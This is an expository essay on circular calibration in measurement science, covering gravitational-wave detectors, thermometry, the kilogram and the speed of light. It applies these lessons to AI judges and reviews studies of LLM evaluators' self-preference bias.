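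Even the Gold Standard, the sensor at the top of the calibration chain, can drift. In June 2019, when the team moved its equipment to another building, the ratio between Hanford's Working Standard and the Gold Standard jumped by 0.36%. The team could not tell from this ratio alone which sensor had changed, but the Working Standard still agreed with the sensors at the ends of the arms, so the Gold Standard must have shifted. The team had not found the cause when it published.

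NIST's calibration contributed an uncertainty of 0.32%. Defects in the mirror coatings led to another large contribution. They had forced the operators to aim the main laser two or three centimetres off centre, so when the calibrator twisted a mirror slightly, the twist looked like a change in length. The total uncertainty was 0.53% for the calibrator at the end of one arm and 0.45% for the other. The team then shook both mirrors at once, at slightly different frequencies, and used the interferometer to compare the two calibrators. They differed by 0.46%, which was within the expected range, and combining them reduced the uncertainty to 0.41%. The comparison could not reduce the 0.32% from NIST's calibration, because both calibrators relied on the same Gold Standard.

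The chain soon exposed an error at Virgo. In its previous run, Virgo had used the wavelength of its main laser as its reference for length, so nobody could compare its calibration directly with LIGO's. It then switched to photon calibrators, with its own sensor to measure their power. *The Advanced Virgo Photon Calibrators* (Estevez, Lagabbe et al., 2020) reports a comparison between this sensor and the Gold Standard at Hanford in February 2019. Measurements on five days agreed to about 0.1% and showed that Virgo's sensor registered only 96.2% of the power the Gold Standard did. The team corrected for this, which removed a bias of 3.92% before the run began. Astronomers judge a source's distance from the strength of its waves, so in a single detector such a bias would cause a distance error of about 4%. Virgo's staff could not have found the bias by repeating measurements with their own sensor,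 just as Roxanne could not test her fuel gauge by reading it again.

### What one national standard could not reveal

After the correction Virgo and LIGO agreed, but both now took their scale from the Gold Standard. As Karki, Bhattacharjee and Savage (2022) point out in *Toward Calibration of the Global Network of Gravitational Wave Detectors*, any error in NIST's calibration would have affected every observatory. If NIST's measurement of power had been 2% off, every detector's measurement of wave strength would also have been 2% off, and comparing the detectors would not have revealed the error. Similarly, two AI judges calibrated against the same reference labels may agree on whatever mistakes the labels contain.

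Between 2005 and 2007, national institutes from nine countries measured the same two laser-power sensors. Most results agreed within their stated uncertainties, but a few differed from the consensus by up to 2%, more than those uncertainties allowed. An institute's stated uncertainty can only account for sources of error that its staff have thought of.

In March 2019 NIST hosted a workshop on the problem and afterwards arranged a direct comparison with the German national institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). Both institutes calibrated a sensor of the type the observatories use, at the same wavelength as the photon calibrators. Their results differed by 0.15%, with an uncertainty of 0.44% (one standard deviation). The report on the comparison concluded that the agreement was close enough to support LIGO's figure of 0.41%.

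The comparison had an uncertainty of 0.44%, so it could easily have missed a real difference of half a percent. The agreement therefore does not mean that either institute was accurate to 0.15%. Nearly all of the uncertainty came from NIST, which has since introduced a new primary standard with an expected uncertainty of about 0.1%, similar to PTB's. This should make later comparisons much more sensitive.

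Karki and colleagues also planned to stop relying on a single institute. For the fourth observing run, which began in 2023, two sensors would travel in a loop between the institutes and the observatories, six months apart, and NIST and PTB would each calibrate both sensors. Repeated measurements at each stop would help show whether a sensor had changed in transit, and any disagreement between the institutes would affect the observatories' records.

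Two institutes that measure laser power could still share an error, so physicists have also developed calibrators that use no light. A Newtonian calibrator is a rotor that spins near the mirror and moves it by gravity. Physicists calculate the force from the gravitational constant, the rotor's masses and its distance from the mirror. At Virgo, the Newtonian and photon calibrators differed by 3%, which was within their estimated uncertainties. This agreement makes a large error in the laser-power scale unlikely, but it is far too coarse to confirm an uncertainty of 0.41%. Rotors also work only at low frequencies (up to 110 cycles per second in Virgo's tests), while photon calibrators cover the range from about 10 to several thousand.

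### The Big Dog

LIGO and Virgo used blind injections to test whether the people who analyse the data would recognise a gravitational wave, which calibration does not show. A small group had permission to imitate a signal by secretly moving the mirrors. Everyone else knew this might happen during a run, but not whether or when it did.

On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded an injected signal that looked like two very dense objects spiralling together and merging. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so it became known as the Big Dog. Using time shifts, as Weber's group had, the analysts estimated that a coincidence that strong would occur by chance about once in 7,000 years. After months of work they had drafted a paper announcing evidence for a detection. They learned that the signal was an injection in March 2011, when the collaboration's leaders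 opened a sealed envelope at a meeting in California.

The exercise tested every stage from the movement of the mirrors to the decision to publish. Since the signal might have been real, the analysts had to treat it as they would a real one and could not adjust their methods to suit a known answer. This safeguard was valuable in a field where Weber's critics had suspected him of choosing his thresholds after seeing the results.

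But one success is weak evidence of how often the analysts would miss a wave, because a search that misses half of all waves would still pass such a test half the time. Levine and Garwin learned much more about their detector's sensitivity from their 100 pulses. The injectors also used general relativity to compute the false signal, just as the searchers used it to compute their templates, so the exercise could not show whether anyone would notice a real wave of an unexpected shape. And moving a mirror is only a surrogate for a wave, so Collins's objection to Weber's calibrations could apply here too.

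An injection can also fail to reveal an error in the detector's scale. If the devices that move the mirrors are 10% weaker than physicists believe, the false signal will be 10% too small. But if the physicists have used the same devices to calibrate the detector's output, they will overestimate every movement, and the false signal will appear to have the intended size. They can find the error only with an independent reference for the force, such as a laser of known power.

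### Calibrating a detector with the waves themselves

Physicists have recently reversed the usual procedure and used gravitational waves to calibrate a detector. In *GW240925 and GW250207* (2026), Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues used two strong signals from merging black holes, which arrived when the Hanford detector's calibration was unreliable, to work out how large the calibration errors were.

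General relativity predicts how the frequency and strength of such a signal change as the black holes approach each other and merge. If Hanford's data depart from the predicted pattern, the detector may be responsible. The team described Hanford's error at each frequency f by a correction factor

η(f) = [1 + δA(f)] exp[i δφ(f)]

where δA is the error in amplitude and δφ is the error in phase. Analysts normally start from on-site measurements of these errors, which are so precise that the wave adds little. This time the team allowed for a wide range of errors at Hanford while keeping the on-site figures for Livingston and Virgo. It then estimated Hanford's errors together with the masses, spins, distance and position of the black holes.

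The first signal, GW240925, arrived on 25 September 2024. One parameter in Hanford's control system did not match the value in the calibration model, which distorted the data by up to about 20% in amplitude and 12 degrees in phase. The team had measured this error on site, so it could check its estimate from the wave against that measurement. The two agreed well, though the estimate from the wave was less precise. The comparison also exposed a long-standing mistake in the analysis, where two parts of the procedure applied the correction using different conventions.

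The second signal, GW250207, arrived on 7 February 2025 and stood out from the noise more than twice as clearly as the first. Hanford had only just reached its normal sensitivity. Heat was still changing the optical behaviour of its mirrors, and some of the monitoring equipment was not yet recording. The team had no reliable on-site measurement, so they had to use the gravitational wave itself to check the detector.

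Livingston and Virgo alone had narrowed the source's position to 80 square degrees (the full Moon covers about 0.2). Adding Hanford's data reduced this to 20. The new position lay outside the area that had seemed most likely from the first two detectors' data, which occasionally happens when a third detector rules out most of that area. If the team had assumed that every detector was perfectly calibrated, it would have reported an area of 5 square degrees, which was more precise than the data justified. It would also have mistaken a calibration error between about 40 and 60 cycles per second for a sign that the black holes' orbit was wobbling.

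If a gravitational-wave signal looks 10% too strong at every frequency, the Hanford detector may be overestimating its strength, or the source may be nearer than expected. Hanford's data alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the overall scale had to come from the other two detectors, and therefore from the laser-power standards used to calibrate them. In 2022, Karki and colleagues estimated that fixing the scale to within 1% using gravitational waves would take hundreds of signals from sources that telescopes had also observed.

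As before, whether the circularity does harm depends on what the physicists want to learn. To locate a source, they rely mainly on differences in when the wave reaches each detector. They assume that relativity describes the wave's shape, but they are not testing that assumption. It could still mislead them if it were wrong, which is why the first signal matters so much. For that signal, the same method and assumption had produced an answer that on-site instruments confirmed.

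Calibrating a detector by assuming that relativity is correct is riskier when the data will be used to test relativity. Suppose that a real wave is 10% stronger at 50 cycles per second than relativity predicts. Physicists who calibrate Hanford this way will conclude that the detector reads 10% too high at that frequency. After they correct for this, the data will agree with relativity. This resembles Titelbaum's no-lose investigation, because the correction removes the evidence that could have counted against the theory.

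Abac and colleagues tested relativity on data that they had not corrected in this way. In most tests, they added possible departures from relativity to their model of the wave and estimated these together with the calibration errors. The other detectors help to separate the two, because a real departure should appear in every detector and a fault at Hanford should appear only there. The team found no departure, and GW250207 gave the tightest limits so far on several kinds of departure. Two of the methods for studying the final stage of the merger could not allow for calibration errors, so the team applied them to Hanford and Livingston separately. The results showed that ignoring Hanford's errors biased the estimates.

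Nobody has an exact solution of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes, so physicists assume the accuracy of an approximate model tuned to computer simulations. Elder (2023) points out in *Black Hole Coalescence* that this is also circular, because physicists must assume such models are valid before they can say anything about the sources, but can establish the models' validity only from the same observations.

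Errors in the models may already matter. In *Impact of numerical-relativity waveform calibration on parametrized post-Einsteinian tests*, Mezzasoma, Haster and Yunes (2026) simulated signals that obeyed relativity and analysed them with a slightly different model, plus a term for departures from the theory. False violations of relativity appeared at signal-to-noise ratios of about 60, or 50 for heavier black holes. GW250207 had a ratio of about 69. When they allowed for the uncertainty in the model's tuning, the false violations disappeared, even at a ratio of 330. These thresholds apply to one older model and to particular masses and spins, so they do not directly cast doubt on the GW250207 results. But if a flaw in a model can look like a failure of relativity, it could presumably also look like a fault in the detector.

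### When there is no second way to look

Burst searches assume less about a wave than template searches do. They need no templates and look for extra power in at least two detectors at the same time. According to Doboszewski and Elder, a burst search picked up LIGO's first signal in September 2015, though with less confidence than the template searches. This showed that the detection did not depend on the templates. Brief noise is more likely to cause a false detection in a burst search, so a match with a template makes the result more credible. Burst searches sometimes do better than template searches, and they recorded higher signal-to-noise ratios for two signals in December 2019 and February 2020. A burst search also picked up GW240925 while the Hanford detector was miscalibrated.

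Another check is to subtract the best-fitting template from the data and examine what is left. If the template missed part of the signal, some of that part should remain in the data from more than one detector. Abac and colleagues found no such remainder for either of their signals.

The masses and spins of the black holes are harder to check because burst searches cannot measure them. Doboszewski and Elder identify five ways scientists reduce their dependence on a theory. Some of their examples come from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that made the first images of black holes, including the one in the galaxy M87.

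| Strategy | What scientists do | Example | Does it help with the masses and spins in a single black-hole merger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Measure the same thing in another way | Estimating the mass of M87's black hole from the motion of nearby stars and gas | No, because the wave is the only evidence |
| Weakening | Vary the assumptions and widen the error bars to match | Blurring the M87 images to the lowest resolution that any of the imaging methods gave | Not much, because the results would become too vague |
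| Explicit comparison | Work out what a particular rival theory predicts | Computing templates from modified theories of gravity | Yes, but few such templates exist |
| Generic effect | Look for something that many rival theories predict | Searching for echoes from a solid surface, which a black hole would not have | Yes |
| Parameterisation | Add adjustable terms that are zero if the theory is right | LIGO and Virgo's tests for departures from relativity | Yes |

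Astronomers cannot use the first strategy on a single merger, but developers of AI judges often can, by checking verdicts against documents, experiments or working software. They therefore have less justification for relying on the other four strategies.

Doboszewski and Elder may be too pessimistic about weakening. Mezzasoma and colleagues used a form of it when they allowed for uncertainty in their model, as did Abac and colleagues when they considered a wide range of errors at Hanford. The wide range made the source's position less precise, but it was still four times more precise than without Hanford. However, a more flexible model may also hide a real departure from relativity. The simulated signals in Mezzasoma and colleagues' study all obeyed the theory, so the study shows that the remedy prevents false alarms but not that a real violation would still be detected.

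The other three strategies look for evidence against relativity. Explicit comparison with a rival theory is the most informative, but it covers only theories that somebody has already worked out. Searches for echoes cover a whole class of objects at once and have so far found nothing. In parameterisation, the most widely used strategy, physicists add a term to the wave's predicted phase and estimate its size from the data. Relativity can fail this test even if nobody has a complete rival theory. However, the method makes small changes to relativity's own templates, so it may miss a departure that looks nothing like the changes physicists chose.

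## How do measurement standards avoid resting only on one another?

LIGO's staff trace the force on their mirrors to NIST, but NIST's own instruments also need checking. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, tell a story about a chain of checks that leads back to its start. As Isaac tells it in *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022), a retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon and sets his watch by the clock in a watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets the clock by the gun, so the two always agree, even if both are an hour slow.

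Metrologists avoid circular calibration by recording how each value traces back to a reference they cannot calibrate against anything better. They test that last reference by comparing methods that are unlikely to share errors. This has worked well for temperature and mass, but it failed for a time with the speed of light, when several methods agreed on a wrong value for more than a decade.

### What a chain of calibrations establishes

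*VIM3 2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology published by the JCGM committee, gives the standard definition of traceability. A measurement result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

Traceability therefore belongs to a result, not to an instrument or a laboratory. If someone drops a calibrated scale, its later readings may not be traceable, even if it still has its calibration sticker. The reference can be the definition of a unit as put into practice, a specified measurement procedure, or a measurement standard such as a weight. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022), a guide for medical laboratories, also lists the certified value of a reference material. The records must include when the laboratory used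 the reference, because references can change, as the Gold Standard did in June 2019. The chain must be unbroken because a single uncalibrated link leaves every result below it with no known relation to the reference. Since every link adds uncertainty, no result can be more certain than the reference it comes from.

A certificate that NIST issued to LIGO in December 2022 shows how these uncertainties combine. NIST's *Report of Calibration (42110C/42111C)* (2022) covers two sensors for laser power, and the uncertainties for one of them fall into three steps:

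1. From electricity to heat. NIST's standard instrument absorbs light and compares the warming with that of an electric heater. Measurements based on the volt and the ohm give the heater's power, with an uncertainty of about 0.006%.
2. From heat to light. The instrument's window blocks a little of the beam, its surface does not absorb everything, and some parts of the surface respond more strongly than others. These effects add about 0.067%.
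3. From NIST's instrument to LIGO's sensor. Staff measure the same beam with each in turn while a monitor tracks its power, which adds about 0.008%.

If the errors are independent, metrologists square the uncertainties, add them and take the square root:

u = √(0.006² + 0.067² + 0.008²) ≈ 0.068%

NIST doubles the total uncertainty of 0.068% to get the 0.14% on the certificate, which gives a range with 95% confidence. Because NIST squares the individual errors before adding them, the largest one accounts for most of the total. If NIST eliminated the electrical and comparison errors, the total would fall only from 0.068% to 0.067%.

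The formula fails when steps share an error. Two independent steps with uncertainties of 0.3% each combine to 0.42%, but if one fault causes both errors, they add up to 0.6%. NIST's certificate describes correlated errors as insignificant, which is a judgment about the equipment, not a result of the calculation. A developer who calibrates one AI judge against another has much less reason to treat correlated errors as insignificant when both judges learned from the same web pages.

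The JCGM warns that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody has made a mistake. Traceability also does not establish that the reference measures the right quantity. For example, a thermometer with a perfect calibration record, when placed in an armpit, measures the temperature there, which may not be the temperature a doctor needs.

This is a greater problem in psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a test of English comprehension. Psychologists often calibrate such tests with the Rasch model, which relates the probability p of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

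ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Even if the answers fit this equation very well, "ability" may not mean comprehension, because it might partly reflect familiarity with tests. Psychologists have to establish the meaning separately, for example by checking whether other measures of comprehension give consistent results. An AI judge's score for "helpfulness" needs the same kind of check, however closely it matches the reference labels.

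### Measuring temperature without a trusted thermometer

Early thermometers had no common reference. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that makers marked them only by "Standards kept by each particular Workman", as quoted in NYU course notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Melting ice and boiling water later gave makers two shared points, but makers still had to divide the scale between those points, and different liquids gave different results. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer marked at the same two points reads 44°C, and a water thermometer reads 26°C.

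Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws of nature). Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a law that gives the temperature for each height. To test that law, they would have to know the temperature as well as the height, but they cannot know the temperature without a thermometer that already relies on such a law.

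Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should produce a mixture exactly halfway between, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Using different theories of heat, neither of which could be tested without a thermometer, John Dalton argued that the true temperature of the mixture was higher than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that it was lower.

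Henri Victor Regnault, who published his main results in 1847, made progress by asking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, rather than which thermometer was correct. He called this requirement comparability. According to NYU's notes, it assumes little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time.

Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed, because two made with different kinds of glass read 305.72°C and 301.08°C when an air thermometer read 300°C. He then built two air thermometers and filled them with air at different densities. They never differed by more than 0.3°C between 0 and 340°C. The air thermometers could have failed too, and Regnault did not have to know the true temperature to run the test.

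Regnault used mercury thermometers in his own apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, even though he had just shown that mercury was unreliable. Chang considers this legitimate. The tubes held so little air that an error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and mercury thermometers disagreed little at low temperatures. Regnault also judged the final readings by whether they agreed, not by how he had obtained them. A measurement can therefore use a flawed instrument as long as the flaw hardly affects the result.

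Comparability also would not reveal an error common to all air thermometers, such as one caused by air expanding unevenly as it warms. When Regnault tried a different gas, the reading differed from the air thermometer's by almost 3°C near 320°C. Chang acknowledges that several types of thermometer might have passed the test while disagreeing with one another, or that none might have passed. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

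Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the first standard was the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that liquids expand roughly in line with that feeling, and built instruments that showed changes in temperature without giving numbers. They then used these instruments to correct the feeling. A cave, for instance, feels warmer in winter than in summer, but the instruments show the reverse. The reason to trust the instruments in such cases was that they agreed with most of what people had felt.

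### Progress or mere agreement?

In *Calibration* (2017), the philosopher Eran Tal says that scientists calibrate a modern instrument to establish a reliable relation between its indications, such as the digits on its display, and features of the object being measured. He argues that they do this by building a model of the whole measurement process. A metal ruler expands on a warm day, for example, so an accurate length depends on a model of how the metal responds to heat. With a different model, the same mark would give a different length. On this view, scientists judge accuracy by whether different instruments, each with its own model, give consistent results, rather than by comparing an instrument with the true value itself.

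Tal's main example is the world's official time. By definition, a second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation associated with a particular change in a caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can cool an atom to absolute zero, so physicists use a model to correct the readings of their caesium clocks. These clocks are too complicated to run all the time, so laboratories use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks. Official time is a weighted average of the simpler clocks' readings, and a clock gets more weight if it has agreed with the average in the past.

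That rule is close to the arrangement in Zanzibar, because a clock gets more weight when it agrees with a group that includes it. If the whole group slowed down together, the weighting would not reveal it. Comparison with the caesium clocks could, because their rate does not depend on the average. A developer who gives more weight to AI judges that agree with the majority is copying the weighting without the independent check that the caesium clocks provide.

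If scientists judge accuracy only by consistency, it is hard to distinguish progress from growing agreement. Chang accepts part of this conclusion and has written that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth".

An argument about very high temperatures illustrates the difficulty. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics proposed other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, or using the expansion of air. Each relied on a law that nobody had tested at such temperatures. NYU's notes quote Chang on the critics' standards: "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Later measurements nevertheless showed that the critics were right and that Wedgwood's temperatures were far too high. The critics' methods were weak for different reasons, so no obvious error could have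 made them all agree.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, uses cases like this to reply to Chang, arguing that a measurement succeeds when methods based on different theories arrive at the same precise number. In the early twentieth century, for instance, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Millikan's oil-drop experiment gave the charge of one electron, and dividing the known charge of a standard amount of electrons by that figure also gave the constant. The jiggling that Perrin used as evidence was a source of error in Millikan's experiment. Other physicists worked from the glow of hot objects and the blue of the sky. The numbers agreed, which is hard to explain unless the world partly determined them.

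Isaac notes that all of these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement was not an independent test of that assumption. Their agreement did support the number, because none of them assumed it. Agreement between methods supports only what the methods do not already assume. If developers trained two AI judges to treat long answers as thorough, the judges' agreement that a long answer is thorough gives no further evidence that it is, even if they have different designs.

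### The kilogram

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms (50 billionths of a kilogram). The copies might have gained mass, or the cylinder might have lost some, but by definition the cylinder's mass was still one kilogram. Comparing it with more copies could not show which of them had stayed the same, because there was nothing else to measure them against.

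The new definition instead fixes the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that is the same everywhere. Laboratories now have two very different ways to produce a kilogram from it.

One uses a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. A coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field, and the operator adjusts the current I until the force on the coil supports the object's weight:

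mg = BLI

Here m is the object's mass, g is the local strength of gravity, B is the strength of the magnetic field and L is the length of the wire. B and L are hard to measure accurately, so the operator also moves the coil through the field at speed v and measures the voltage this produces, U = BLv. Combining the two equations removes both B and L:

m = UI / (gv)

Lasers measure the speed, and a separate instrument measures gravity. Quantum effects link the voltage and current, and therefore the mass, to h.

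The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. The atoms form a regular pattern of identical cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. If a cube has sides of length a, a sphere of volume V contains

N = 8V / a³

atoms. X-rays give a, and lasers give the sphere's diameter. Physicists can calculate the mass of one silicon atom from h and other well-measured constants. They multiply it by N, then correct for flaws in the crystal and for the thin layer of oxide on its surface. A wrong value for local gravity would spoil the result from a Kibble balance but not the count of atoms, and a mistake about the oxide would do the opposite.

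In 2013 the international Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities set conditions for adopting the new definition of the kilogram. At least three independent experiments, including both methods, had to give consistent values of h with uncertainties of no more than 50 parts in a billion, and at least one had to have an uncertainty of no more than 20. Laboratories also had to compare their weights with the old cylinder as directly as possible and test their procedures for passing on the new kilogram.

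The experiments reached the required uncertainties, but their results differed by more than those uncertainties implied. Stock and Davidson (2026) write in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that some of the eight results available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. At least one team had evidently overlooked or underestimated a source of error. The committee still recommended the new definition, but asked the national institutes to issue kilograms based on a consensus value, not on their own experiments alone, until the experiments agreed better.

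Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) report the latest comparison in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*. Ten institutes sent weights to the BIPM, which compared them with its own metal standards. Six institutes had used Kibble balances, one had used a closely related device called a joule balance, and three had used silicon spheres. The ten results ranged from 51 micrograms below the old metal kilogram to 9.5 micrograms above it, with uncertainties between about 12 and 54 micrograms. The organisers checked these differences with a chi-squared test, which divides each result's distance from the average by that result's uncertainty, then squares these values and adds them up. The total was 5.5, and anything above 16.9 would have failed. Chance alone would produce a total this low about one time in five, so the agreement was not suspiciously good.

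The two weights from China's institute disagreed by 195 micrograms. Nobody could find the cause, so the institute and the organisers agreed to leave one of them out. The two weights from Germany's PTB have disagreed slightly in all three comparisons since 2019, and two years of investigation did not explain why. The institute from Chinese Taipei measured only the surface layer of its silicon sphere and took the other values from PTB, so its result could not reveal an error in PTB's figures. The organisers left this result out of the average because of a rule about BIPM membership, not because it relied on PTB's values.

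The three comparisons put the new kilogram 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms below the old one, an average of 14.9. The committee set the consensus value at 12 micrograms below, with an uncertainty of 20, from 1 March 2026. The previous value was 7 micrograms below, and the committee limits each change to 5 so that the world's weights do not shift whenever an experiment improves or a new laboratory joins. The consensus value therefore differs from the best estimate by 2.9 micrograms, which is small compared with the uncertainty, and anyone can read about the difference in the published report.

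One of the committee's criteria for ending this arrangement is that at least five experiments must give consistent results in two comparisons in a row. Agreement is improving. The gap between the Canadian and German results, which have some of the smallest uncertainties, fell from 50 micrograms in the 2021 comparison to 28 in the latest, with an uncertainty of 18 in both.

The BIPM still uses metal standards to link one comparison to the next. It has twelve, and uses three of them only once every five years so that it can detect wear in the others. For this purpose, the standards need to be stable but no longer need to be accurate. The committee currently estimates the mass of the old cylinder at 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms. Before 2019, its mass was exactly 1 kilogram by definition.

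### When laboratories follow one another

*Escape from Zanzibar* describes a case in which different methods agreed on a wrong value, although Isaac's account of Avogadro's constant makes such agreement look very reliable. In 1935 Albert Michelson's collaborators published the most precise measurement of the speed of light yet, based on nearly 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Other physicists then obtained almost the same speed with a different method, using an electrical device to vary the brightness of a beam, but the accepted value jumped after the war.

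| Year | Experimenter | Speed of light (km/s) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. His value was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. Looking back in 1957, he noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied. It seemed very unlikely that unrelated errors would all be of similar size and in the same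 direction.

Birge explained that a new experiment usually has many faults and at first gives a result far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects faults one by one until the result is close to what everyone expects, and "then he stops!" Each correction may be justified, but the remaining faults happen to leave the result near the accepted value. Experimenters who used different methods therefore shared an error because they had all read the same accepted value.

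Birge's own analysis contributed to the problem. He divided the 1935 observations into good and bad ones and based the uncertainty of 6 on the good ones. The spread of all the observations was 13.3, and on that basis the modern value would not have been very surprising. The uncertainty of 6 may have made the result look more secure than it was. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), who also discuss measurements of the speed of light, argue in *Uncertainty* that investigating what might be wrong with a measurement is valuable even if it doesn't produce a number.

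Radar engineers helped reveal the mistake. During the Second World War, British and American aircraft found their position by timing radio signals to and from the ground, and the calculation required the speed of light. With Birge's value, a distance of 100 km would be wrong by about 5.5 metres. Engineers working on the British system noticed that a higher speed removed most of their errors. In the United States, Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with ground surveys and found a similar discrepancy. After finding no equipment fault that explained it, he used the surveyed distances to calculate the speed of light. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the discrepancy and arrived at almost the same speed. The ground surveys were an anchor because the surveyors had not used the speed of light and had no stake in its value.

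There were other such cases. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined 306 published estimates of particle properties and found that 7% fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. In seven other sets of estimates, the median was 14%. These results are better evidence of overconfidence than of imitation, because overlooked errors could explain them even if nobody had followed anyone else.

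Richard Feynman told a well-known story about a slower drift. Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later results rose a little at a time, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their result was far from Millikan's. Isaac describes the end of the episode as more of a break, in which X-ray measurements displaced Millikan's oil-drop value. The table also shows a plateau followed by a jump. Either pattern could arise if experimenters stop looking for errors too soon, and the remedy would be the same.

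That remedy is blind analysis, in which experimenters hide the result from themselves until they have finished correcting it. It hides a measured value, whereas a blind injection hides whether a signal is real. In 2021 a team at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, used blind analysis to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Someone outside the team changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret shift. They removed those six shifts only after every group had finished, and the clock shift only after comparing results and deciding to publish. Because the groups did not know the true result, they could not stop when the answer looked right. Developers could use the same method when they revise an AI judge's instructions, by hiding its scores on the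 final test until the revisions are complete.

The muon result differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, which many physicists took as a possible sign of unknown particles. In 2025 theorists revised the prediction, and the discrepancy largely disappeared, while the measurement still stood. Blinding had kept the experimenters from adjusting their result to fit a prediction that later changed. But it could not have exposed a fault in the magnet or the detectors that all six groups relied on. This is one reason physicists in Japan are building an experiment that measures the same quantity differently.

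## How often do AI judges share the errors of the models they judge?

Most AI judges learned from overlapping sets of web pages, and some learned from one another's outputs. Physicists with far less in common once used four different methods and still agreed on a wrong speed of light, because they had all read the same accepted value.

A judge can share a model's errors for several reasons. It may favour text that it or a related model wrote. It may have written part of the model's training data. Even a judge from a different company may make the same mistakes as the model, because the companies used similar data and methods. Favouritism has turned out to be smaller than early studies suggested. Mistakes shared across companies are common, and they are harder to avoid because switching to another company's judge may not remove them.

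### Does a judge favour its own work?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models compare summaries of news articles, including some the models had written. The models tended to prefer their own summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly.

A model that prefers its own summary may have written the better one. Later studies therefore counted only the cases in which a judge chose its own answer even though another model's was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this method still exaggerates models' bias toward their own answers. A model that answers a question wrongly will probably also struggle to grade answers to it, so it may pick a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it.

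To separate the two effects, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and kept the better answer as the alternative. They then measured self-preference as

P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

They re-ran four earlier studies in this way, including the one on news summaries, with 37,448 comparisons in total. This left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 47% of the time, but the figures imply that it chose another model's inferior summary about 70% of the time, the opposite of favouritism. Some bias remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers to exam questions 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43%.

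Most of what researchers had called self-preference was judges failing on questions they could not answer themselves. This is good news for anyone who wants to rank models fairly, but less reassuring for a developer who wants a judge to catch errors, because Qwen2.5-72B still chose other models' wrong answers in more than 40% of cases.

Most of the models in that study are now old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, several of them from late 2025, on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose the one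 designated in advance 43% of the time, so its bias towards its own answers was about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 23 points against its own answers.

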